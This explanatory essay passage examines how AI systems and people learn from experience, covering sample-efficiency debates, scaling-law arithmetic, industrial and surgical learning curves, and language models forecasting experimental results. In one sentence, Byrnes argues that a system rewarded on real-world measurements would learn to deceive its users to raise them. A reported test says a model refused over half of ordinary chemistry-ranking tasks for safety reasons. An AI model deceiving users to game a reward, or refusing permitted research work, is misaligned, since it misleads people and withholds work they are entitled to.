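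Models also have difficulty combining skills within a session. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of simple tasks and tested them on tasks that combined these. Success depended heavily on whether a model identified the task as a combination and matched each skill to the right step. Learning every combination separately isn't feasible, because even 20 skills and four steps give 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations.

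If someone needs a new model to use one fact today, putting it in the session is clearly better than training it into the weights. But a skill like writing correct proofs requires making thousands of small choices well, and changing the weights is the only known way to get most of the improvement.

### The era of experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that most further progress in AI must come from systems that act and learn from the results. They think that AI companies have used up much of the best human text, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. They point out that a model trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and would have had to make predictions and test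 them to find out where Newton was wrong.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton say they want systems that learn continuously over months or years, with rewards that come from the world rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more, which another program checked.

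Dwarkesh, who interviewed Sutton later that year, replied that imitation and experience work together. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned from human games first and still beat the best human players. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added that animals don't start from nothing either, since a newborn zebra can run within an hour or so. He sees pretraining as a crude substitute for the evolution that prepared the zebra.

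Byrnes objected instead to the choice of rewards. He argued that a system trained on measurements like these would learn to raise them by any means that worked, including deceiving its users.

Silver and Sutton are right that imitation can't teach a model facts that are missing from its training data. For example, it could not have taught a model in 1725 how Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's predictions. But the experiments with GRPO support Dwarkesh's reply, because practice worked only when prior knowledge already made some successes possible. AlphaProof is also weaker evidence for Silver and Sutton's wider claim than it looks, because its 100 million proofs, like AlphaZero's games, contained no new observations of the world. They show how far a system can get by trial and error within known rules, but an assistant for human health has no such rules.

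### Why mathematics and programming came first

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 89 × 97 works. A computer can check millions of such answers, so a company doesn't have to pay someone to grade each attempt. Programs called proof assistants can check every step of a formal proof, even if nobody has proved the theorem before.

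In mathematics, as in chess, the learner lacks computation rather than facts. Programming is nearly as convenient to practice, because a program can run on a computer much like the one where people will use it, so the practice is close to a real trial and takes only seconds.

GRPO requires several attempts at the same question, so that differences in the scores come from differences in the answers. A doctor can't give the same patient eight different treatments, each starting from the same condition. She would have to compare groups of patients, which takes far more trials.

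The length of each attempt matters too. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each takes ten seconds to write and check, the first success takes just under three hours on average. If each attempt takes a month, as it might when testing advice about sleep, it takes about 83 years, unless many people try different advice at once.

The checks are imperfect even in mathematics and programming. A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and GRPO will then reinforce the bad reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, success on the longest problems rose by four or five percentage points. They could do this because they had generated the problems with their own software, so every correct step was known. Tests of ordinary programs are also incomplete. They can show that a booking system charges the right price, but not whether customers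 will understand the page. Somebody has to watch customers use it to find that out.

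## How much experience people and machines need

Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, takes in about 200 million words by age 18. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel compares this with the text used to train the most capable language models, which he estimates at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He thinks AI companies have mostly made progress by adding data, and that their models still learn much less from each piece of it than people do.

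Dividing 10 trillion and 200 trillion by 200 million gives ratios of 50,000 and one million. The lower end of this range is better supported because some companies have published their totals. DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, which gives ratios of 75,000 and 180,000. Samuel Knoche includes these totals in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), the LessWrong post whose way of counting imagined trials Byrnes criticised. Knoche argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons.

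The human word count may be too high. Knoche cites recordings suggesting that children under four hear only a few million words a year from adults, while Patel's rate would give almost 12 million. On the other hand, a model learns dozens of languages and some law, medicine and programming from its text, and no person learns all that from 200 million words.

### Driving and StarCraft

Patel also points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at 30 miles per hour. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Knoche, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance system, which a person has to supervise.

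As in the parking example, the ratio depends on whether the teenager's earlier years count. Patel says that even if they do, she still needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than the companies. At the same 30 miles per hour, and with about 90,000 waking hours in 16 years, the ratios come out like this:

| What counts as the teenager's experience | Waymo's hours ÷ hers | Tesla's hours ÷ hers |
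|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of driving practice | 450,000 | 17 million |
| The practice and 16 years awake | 100 | 3,700 |

So Patel's claim fits Tesla's miles but not Waymo's, unless one also counts the billions of miles that Waymo's software has driven in simulation.

Neither company's mileage measures how much driving its system needed to learn. Waymo's cars drove those 270 million miles after the company had decided they could manage without a driver. The cars also drive to a higher standard than a new driver does, since Waymo reports that they have 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers in the same cities. The systems may have needed far fewer miles to learn, but outsiders don't know how many.

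The numbers are better for the computer game StarCraft II, because software records all the play. Two players gather materials, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned to copy people from recordings of 971,000 games. At ten minutes each, these add up to about 18 years of play. Copying alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players. Twelve versions then practised against one another and their predecessors for 44 days, with 16,000 games running at once for each version. The three main versions finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

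Accounts of how long AlphaStar practised differ widely, partly because the paper gives no total. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced an earlier version that had trained for 14 days, gives a figure of 200 years, the most that any single version played. For the final program, Knoche estimates 13,300 years across all twelve versions, based on the number of decisions the training software handled per second. That seems about right, since 192,000 simultaneous games for 44 days would total 23,000 years if they ran at normal speed. A person who has played for 10,000 hours has a little over one year of experience.

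AlphaStar's practice would have achieved little without the human recordings. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues trained a version with no human data. It reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the game's own "very easy" opponent. They explain that a beginner who has learned to fight on the ground is extremely unlikely to discover by chance the long sequence of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well.

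### Evolution and the genome

If evolution did for animals what pretraining does for models, as Karpathy suggested, then people have had a very long pretraining too. Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain the results of that much training. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it has about 3 billion letters that need only two bits each, so 0.75 gigabytes is closer. He estimates that current frontier models have 5 trillion parameters (weights), which take up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for the brain's learning process and good goals for it to pursue, and that the equivalent of training happens within each lifetime.

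This is a good argument against inheriting a large store of facts, but a small amount of prior knowledge can greatly reduce the experience needed. The five words "The code is a birthday" reduced the thief's list from 10,000 codes to 366. Knoche suggests that curiosity may be something compact that evolution supplied. A program called Agent57, which earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a well-known test, including games where earlier programs had rarely found a reward.

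Patel's other reply is about what happens after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, he says, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a model to learn. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

Evolution can't explain this difference, because by then the model has been pretrained too. Patel offers no measurements, though, and his comparison leaves out what a model can learn from a manual within one session. The difference is therefore clearest for skills a model has to learn by changing its weights.

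### Sights and sounds

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that, counting all of this, a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 100 billion, the ratio of a model's training text to a person's experience falls to between 100 and 2,000.

Knoche gets a very different figure by counting bits. A measurement of guinea-pig eyes suggests that each fibre of the optic nerve carries about 10 bits per second. A person has about a million fibres per eye, but both eyes see much the same scene, so he counts them as 1.2 eyes, which gives 12 million bits per second. At that rate, a child receives about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits in the 200 million seconds they are awake before the age of 12. He estimates that 40 trillion tokens of text contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, at 4 bits per token. On this count, the child has had 15 times more data than the model.

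At 4 bits per token, the child in Knoche's estimate has seen the equivalent of 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times Patel's figure for all the senses combined. Most of the difference comes from how Knoche and Patel convert sights into tokens. Much of what the eye sends is also repetitive, as Knoche acknowledges. Ten minutes of looking at a kitchen wall counts as billions of bits by his method, but a child learns almost nothing from it.

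Blind people are a better test of whether this visual data matters. Byrnes believes vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he says he did not check the figure. Yet people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that require a sense they lack. If losing that much data has so little effect, the amount of data can hardly be why people learn so well. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts a child's visual data should also count the pictures used to train a model.

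The amount of data a blind child still gets is uncertain. Knoche guesses that the other senses might supply roughly as much data as sight, which would give a blind child half of a sighted child's total rather than 1%. Even so, this evidence makes it hard to explain the gap by the amount that people see. The kind of data a child gets could still explain it, because a blind child can also pick up a cup, drop it and hear it break.

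Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no figure for them, and it isn't obvious why signs shouldn't count as words.

### The size of the brain

Larger models learn more from the same data, and the brain is very large. According to Patel, it has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to, but if it is one, the brain is 20 times the size of a 5-trillion-parameter model. Perhaps a model as large as the brain would learn as efficiently as a person.

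Patel tests this idea with a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured each one's *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. The results roughly fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. People call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the researchers trained to test their results.

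The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A compute-optimal model is one that splits a fixed amount of computation between size and data so as to make the loss as low as possible. At that point, making the model 1% larger reduces the loss by as much as adding 1% more data. This requires

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β,

so the size penalty is β/α, or 0.82, times the data penalty.

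Now let the model become infinitely large. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. Since the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

An infinitely large model would therefore need 8.5 times less data than the compute-optimal one, and a model 20 times larger would need about 4.5 times less. Dividing even the lowest ratio in Patel's range, 50,000, by 8.5 would leave a factor of nearly 6,000 unexplained.

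The exact constants make little difference. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found errors in the original fit and corrected the exponents to about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the factor to 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to different text and got 0.353 for both exponents, which also gives 7.1.

The factor of 8.5 applies only to compute-optimal models. Companies often train a smaller model on much more text than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Its size penalty is then larger relative to its data penalty, so making it larger helps more. The same calculation gives a factor of 29 for a model trained on ten times the compute-optimal amount of data for its size, and 140 for one trained on a hundred times the compute-optimal amount. This could explain more of the gap, but nowhere near all of it.

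The formula may also be wrong for anything like a brain. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model on at least 5 billion tokens, 25 times the number of words a person meets by 18. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and a person who has met 200 million words has only about 0.000002 words per synapse. Those five models did worse than expected, so they don't support the idea that size makes up for missing data.

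Low loss also differs from skill. Language models in 2022 already predicted the next word better than people do, according to Knoche, but people could do many things those models could not. The formula estimates how much text a model needs to predict text well, and it may be of little use for estimating how much experience a learner needs to argue a case well in court.

### The dispute between Knoche and Byrnes

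Knoche accepts that people currently learn from less data than machines, but he thinks several ordinary causes can explain most of the difference. People start with better prior knowledge and have larger networks. They probably also practise in their heads, much as Dreamer 4 and EfficientZero V2 practise inside a world model.

He adds that AI companies have had little reason to use less text. Training a model four times on the same text, for example, works almost as well as training it on four times as much new text, but new text has usually been cheaper. He also describes an experiment that gave a model prior knowledge without any human text. Researchers first trained the model to predict grids of cells that change according to hidden rules, and it then learned language about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The gain seems to have come from practice at working out rules from examples.

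Knoche considers network size the most important factor for self-driving cars, because the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. The brain has thousands of times more synapses. Such a network resembles small models trained on far more than the compute-optimal amount of data, and the formula predicts that enlarging these models reduces the data they need the most. But nobody has shown that the formula holds for driving.

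Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with Waymo's data, because she can also draw on her earlier life. But he thinks a fair comparison still favours the brain. Suppose engineers gave an existing general-purpose learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with as many books and videos as they liked, followed by 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes says no known program would then be able to drive as well as a person. If one could, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

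Knoche concedes that some ideas are still missing, but doubts that the method would be so much easier. He gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with perhaps two years of varied real driving and a few standard techniques, could learn to drive as well as a person. The resulting network might be too big for a car, and training it could take a lot of computation. Byrnes rejects both excuses. He admits that the picture of the brain as an enormous language model "hangs together", but doubts it because brains keep learning throughout life and their circuits look nothing like a language model's layers.

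The two also disagree about computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a system with human-level intelligence, mainly because of what he thinks the brain computes. Knoche thinks training would take at least a thousand times more computing power, since most known ways of learning from less data use more computation.

Byrnes's challenge is a better test than the mileage figures because it also allows the machine 18 years' worth of experience, in virtual worlds, before it learns to drive. But it is weaker evidence than a failed experiment would be, since a company might have other reasons for not trying it. The training is expensive, and Waymo already has a product that works.

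### Where to start counting

Knoche's imagined program drives continuously for two years, or about 17,500 hours. That is nearly 900 times the teenager's 20 hours of practice, so the program would be a very slow learner if the count starts with the first driving lesson. If the count starts at birth, the teenager has had 90,000 waking hours and the program has needed only a fifth as many. Including evolution would favour the program even more, although nobody knows how to convert the lives of her ancestors into hours of practice.

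Where to start counting experience depends on what somebody wants to find out. A company that already has a trained model and wants it to handle insurance claims should count the extra examples it will need and compare them with what a new employee needs. Someone building a self-driving car from nothing has to count everything the system learns from, including simulated miles if computing power is scarce. Neither count measures how good a learning method is in itself. That would require both learners to start with the same knowledge and receive the same data, which nobody can arrange for a child and a computer.

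The number of learners also matters. Each teenager has to practise for herself, while a company can copy a trained network into every car. If a network takes 9 million hours to train and runs in a million cars, that is nine hours of training per car, less than half what the teenager needed. Patel and Knoche agree on this point, and both expect that companies can automate a lot of work with systems that learn far less efficiently than people. The advantage is smaller for a job that changes every week, because the company would have to collect new data before it had earned back the cost of the old data.

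## Hands-on knowledge and forecasts of results in industry and science

Factories have kept records of practice for much longer than AI companies have. In 1936, the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a paper on how the cost of an aeroplane falls as a factory builds more of the same model. Each doubling of the total number built cut the cost by about the same percentage. *Learning and Experience Curves* (1981) puts the typical fall in assembly time at 20% per doubling, a pattern engineers call an 80% curve.

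### Working out an 80% curve

Wright's hypothesis, as *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* describes it, was about the average labour cost of all the planes built so far. Suppose the first plane takes 100,000 hours of work. On an 80% curve, the first two planes take 80,000 hours each on average, the first four 64,000 and the first eight 51,200. The average for n planes is

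A(n) = A(1) × n^(−b), where b = −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32.

The first 100 planes therefore average about 22,700 hours each. The newest plane always takes fewer hours than the average. For example, if the first plane takes 100,000 hours and the first two average 80,000, the second takes 60,000.

Progress per plane slows quickly. Halving the average takes about 3.1 doublings of the number of planes built, or 8.6 times as many planes. A factory that has built ten planes must build 76 more to halve its average, while one that has built 1,000 must build 7,600 more.

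### Whether practice causes the savings

*The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) points out that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. He offered three explanations for it, and only one was that workers get better with practice. The other two were that a factory that builds many planes can buy better tools and that it spreads its machine setup time over more planes.

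The curve can appear when nobody learns anything from production. Suppose a factory's total output doubles every two years, and its costs fall by 20% every two years because other companies keep inventing better machines. Its records will show a perfect 80% curve. Lower costs can also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. When governments subsidise a new industry to bring its costs down, the subsidy works as intended only if production itself causes the savings.

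In an earlier study from 2001, Thompson separated some of these causes using records of the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American shipyards built during the Second World War. The government ordered the ships for the war, so falling costs had not caused the high output. The labour needed per ship dropped fast, which economists had treated as a classic case of learning by doing. Thompson found that much of the gain came from the yards' continued investment in new equipment. The yards also gained some of their speed by sacrificing quality, and the hurried work left more ships with cracks.

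Practice does seem to cause some improvement, but not necessarily in the workers themselves. In 2013, Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson published a study of a car factory that had just started making new models. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. When a second shift of workers started later, it made about as few defects as the first shift was making by then. Much of what the first shift had learned was apparently built into the factory's equipment and procedures, so the new workers could benefit from it without repeating the early mistakes.

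### Surgeons and their patients

Surgery depends more on one person's hands than building a car does. In 2007, Andrew Vickers and colleagues reported on 7,765 men with prostate cancer whose prostates had been removed by one of 72 surgeons. After adjusting for how serious each man's cancer was before the operation, they found that the chance of the cancer returning within five years was 17.9% if the surgeon had done ten such operations before and 10.7% if the surgeon had done 250. Further experience made little difference. The gap between 10 and 250 operations is one extra relapse for every 14 patients.

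The group's summary in *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve* adds that the most experienced surgeons cured nearly all patients whose cancer was still confined to the prostate. The researchers concluded that when such a patient relapses, the surgeon's technique is usually the reason.

Robot-assisted surgery has a similar learning curve. The review *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* describes a study of how often surgeons left cancer cells at the edge of the tissue they removed. The risk was 15.3% for a surgeon with ten previous robot-assisted operations and 6.7% for one with 250.

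All these surgeons had studied anatomy and watched other surgeons before they operated on their own, so the curve shows how much they still had to learn. It may exaggerate the effect of practice, though, because nobody assigned patients to surgeons at random, and a surgeon with poor results may stop operating before reaching 250 operations. It is also unclear how surgeons learn to prevent a relapse that happens years later. They probably rely on quicker feedback, such as the laboratory report on the removed tissue.

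Experience with one technique can interfere with learning another. In a later study by Vickers and colleagues, surgeons who had switched from open surgery to keyhole surgery had worse results with the new method than surgeons who had started with it.

### The TEA laser

Experts sometimes leave out a fact because they don't realise that it matters. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser first built in Quebec. None succeeded using written information alone. Every laboratory that got a laser to work had been in personal contact with somebody who already had a working one. Talking to a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

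In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes why some copies of a laser failed. The circuit diagram showed a wire between an electrode and a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, but not how long the wire should be. The capacitor was big and heavy, so people working from the diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the wire too long. A long wire has high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser would not work. People who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too.

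Collins calls this *tacit knowledge*, which people have but don't write down. Nobody can put into words what a darts player knows about her throw, but here the instruction "Keep this wire short" would have been enough. A physicist might even have worked it out from circuit theory, if she had thought of the wire as part of the circuit. The laboratories were more like the video-game players who saw decoy blocks everywhere and didn't know which ones to investigate. By seeing a working laser, the visitors learned where to look, even if they couldn't have said why the frame was there.

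### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Traditional bows and kayaks are very well designed, although the people who developed them knew no modern physics. Some researchers think people reasoned their way to these designs, while others think each generation kept small improvements without needing to understand them. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested the second idea with a wheel that rolled down a sloping rail.

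The wheel had four weights that students could slide along its spokes. According to CNRS, the French research organisation, the wheel went faster if the weights were close to the axle, and it accelerated more if its centre of mass started high up. Students took turns in chains of five, and each had five tries. Each student after the first saw the settings and speeds from the previous student's last two tries.

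The wheels got faster along the chain. To see whether the students' understanding improved too, the researchers showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. Later students did no better on this test than earlier ones.

In other chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person, but this did not improve understanding overall. Many theories covered only one of the two factors, and students who received such a theory tended to neglect the other factor. So an explanation can limit what the next learner tries, much as the picture of a princess stopped players from exploring the rest of their game.

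Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the experiment, praised it but questioned how much it shows. He told Scientific American, in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that imperfect understanding still counts as understanding. The students did not move the weights at random, and they avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects.

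A stronger objection came in 2021, when François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment and found that understanding did improve along with the wheel. The original result may therefore be unreliable. Even if it is reliable, the wheel was easy to improve by trial and error. Each try was quick and gave an exact speed, and a bad design did no harm, whereas a kayak builder who gets the design wrong may not be able to try again.

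### Advice for beginners in a laboratory

Language models can explain much that a written protocol leaves out, so they might save beginners some trial and error. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. They had eight weeks to do five biology tasks and could attempt each one as often as they liked. Neither group had any teaching apart from safety training and a short course on using language models.

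Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). Subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. There were some signs that the models helped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the group with access to a model. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.6.

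Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, ahead of any single language model. Video may be a better way to learn manual skills. Language models made a bigger difference on biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. Both groups practised, so the trial measured what advice adds to practice when the learner knows too little to tell good advice from bad. It did not compare reasoning with practice.

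### Predicting results in neuroscience

A more direct test of reasoning is to ask forecasters to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs the experiment, or at least before they could have seen the result. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took summaries of recent papers and made a second version of each with a different result. Forecasters had to choose the real one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, and the language models averaged 81.4%.

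The researchers measured how well each model predicted the text of each version, and counted the better-predicted version as the model's choice. The models did not write out any reasoning. They did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the background and methods too.

The models might also have seen the papers during training. Luo and colleagues looked for texts that a model predicted much better than an ordinary compression program did, a sign of memorisation. They found this sign for the Gettysburg Address but not for the test summaries. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online before training ended.

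It is less clear that the models were reasoning as a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained small models on scientific text written backwards, which still matched or beat the human experts on the same test. Published results evidently contain patterns that help predict new ones, and a program can learn these patterns in a form no scientist would recognise.

### Choosing between research ideas

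In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models can predict which of two AI research ideas will do better on a set of standard tests. Existing models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, even when they could search earlier papers. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past comparisons and their outcomes, and it picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. At least one idea in every new pair came out after the model's training data ended, and its search tool could find only papers from before that date.

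They also tried training the model on its own reasoning that had led to correct answers, and it scored about 48%. The skill therefore came from studying the results of thousands of other people's trials, and the model's own reasoning added nothing.

On a harder set of 45 pairs, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time. Groups of five experts voting on each pair were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. The difference is only seven pairs. The system also scored 63.6% on ideas from 35 unpublished research projects, which were a better check on memorisation.

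*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on past comparisons, the model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. A version that explained its reasoning before choosing scored 71.4%. The new ideas in this main test came from the same years as the training ideas, so the test was easier than predicting future research.

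Choosing a winner is also easier than predicting by how much it will win. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models the earlier experiments and scores from each project and asked them to predict the exact scores of 1,173 AI experiments run for the study. They measured each error against the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 on this scale.

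Training an AI system involves chance, so nobody could get the error down to zero. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.21. The best models were about halfway between these two figures.

### Predictions in chemistry, physics and biology

Results in the natural sciences have been harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025, too late to be in the models' training data. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a number or a description. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%.

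Unlike the models, the experts knew which results they could predict. Their predictions were correct about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was very predictable. The models were correct about 20% of the time in both cases. Luo and colleagues had found that models' confidence matched their accuracy, but they calculated confidence from the models' probabilities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models how sure they were.

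*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer, stronger models than those in that test, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and gave them up to eight hours per task to read papers and run calculations. A typical task was to rank a set of chemical reactions by how much product they would yield. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. Opus 5.5 had the best score, 0.478, although it refused more than half of the tasks for safety reasons. Across all the systems, a typical attempt put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

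Most of these tasks came from published papers, so Tu and colleagues added 16 based on unpublished laboratory results. Twelve of the thirteen systems still did better than chance. Their scores depended heavily on the question. Every system scored at least 0.89 when ranking a set of battery liquids by how well they conduct electricity, but none scored above 0.07 when ranking nearly the same liquids by the range of voltages they can withstand.

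Astra's predictions were no better at its highest effort setting than at medium effort, although it typically worked almost five times as long. The researchers found that systems often spent their time carefully calculating something that did not determine the result. One would expect this if the systems lacked facts about the world rather than computation.

### How forecasts save experiments

Even a forecaster that is often wrong can save a laboratory a lot of work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, ten of which would work, and an experiment always shows whether an idea works. A forecaster sorts the ideas into good and bad, and is equally accurate for both kinds. The laboratory tests only the ideas the forecaster calls good.

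| Forecaster's accuracy | Ideas to test | Working ideas found | Experiments per working idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 64% | 39 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 77% | 28 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 18 | 9 | 2 |

The accuracies in the middle rows are similar to those in the studies above, although those studies tested a slightly different task, choosing between two options. At 64% accuracy, the laboratory needs about six experiments per success instead of ten. The 1/α rule applies here too, because the forecast raises the chance that each attempt succeeds. The saving would be most useful to AI systems that carry out research, which can produce hundreds of ideas in the time it takes to test one. Mule and colleagues built their model for this kind of shortlisting, but they have not yet shown that it saves experiments in practice.

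The laboratory still has to do those 39 experiments, because about five in six of the recommended ideas will fail and the forecast can't show which. It also loses 3.6 of its ten working ideas without ever learning that they work.

A forecaster is more useful when its confidence shows how likely it is to be right, because a laboratory can then skip the experiments whose results it can already predict and spend its money on the uncertain ones, which also provide the most information. The experts in *SciPredict*, unlike the models, could guide a laboratory in this way, though even their most confident predictions were wrong about one time in five.

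If the laboratory tests only the ideas that the forecaster recommends, it will never discover that the forecaster wrongly rejects a whole class of ideas. Asking several AI systems instead of one may not help much, because Tu and colleagues found that the systems' rankings agreed with one another more than with the measurements (average correlations of 0.52 and 0.33). A better safeguard is to also test a few of the rejected ideas, chosen at random. Those results can also help train the next forecaster, which would otherwise learn only about the kinds of ideas that the last one recommended.

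## How fast people and AI systems can improve themselves

A good forecast saves a laboratory time as well as money, because nobody has to wait for an experiment that the laboratory decides to skip. How long it takes to learn a skill by trial and error depends on how many trials the learner needs, how long each one takes and how many can run at once. If a skill takes n trials of length t, and m of them can run side by side, the learner needs a time of about

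n × t/m.

In a study by Vickers and colleagues, surgeons' results levelled off after 250 prostate operations. A surgeon who does two a week takes almost two and a half years to reach that number. She can only do one at a time, whereas the StarCraft program AlphaStar fitted centuries of practice into 44 days by playing thousands of games at once.

Running trials side by side helps less when each trial depends on the one before. A cook who changes her recipe after tasting each cake has to wait for one to bake before she can start the next. She could bake ten versions at once, but then she would have to choose all ten recipes before tasting any of them.

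### How much faster thinking can help

Suppose a learner spends a share s of her time on trials and waiting for their results, and the rest thinking. If her thinking becomes f times faster, work that used to take an hour takes s + (1 − s)/f hours. The work as a whole therefore speeds up by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/f).

As f grows, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. Someone who spends half her time waiting can at most double her pace, even if she thinks infinitely fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about computers with several processors.

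The basketball player testing a new grip might take 15 seconds per shot and spend three of them thinking. The other 12 go to the trial itself, so her s is 0.8, and even infinitely fast thinking would make her only 1.25 times as fast. A program that learns to park in a simulator can speed up much more, because its trials are computation too. A computer ten times as fast runs both the thinking and the trials ten times as fast.

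In a drug trial, researchers might spend a year on planning and analysis and five years following the patients. Follow-up then takes 5/6 of the total time, so even if planning and analysis were instant, the trial would be only 1.2 times as fast. Recruiting more patients makes the result more certain, but the researchers still have to wait five years to see who relapses. They could look for an earlier sign instead, such as a change in the blood, but somebody must first have followed enough patients to learn that the sign predicts relapse.

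The limit applies to thinking that is faster but no better, because better thinking can also reduce the number of trials. If a laboratory tests drugs one at a time, at six years each, and the tenth is the first that works, it needs 60 years. With a forecaster good enough to cut the number of tests to two, it needs 12 years. Even a perfect forecaster could not get this below six years, because the laboratory would still have to test the drug that works, unless people were willing to take it untested.

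### Limits in the outside world

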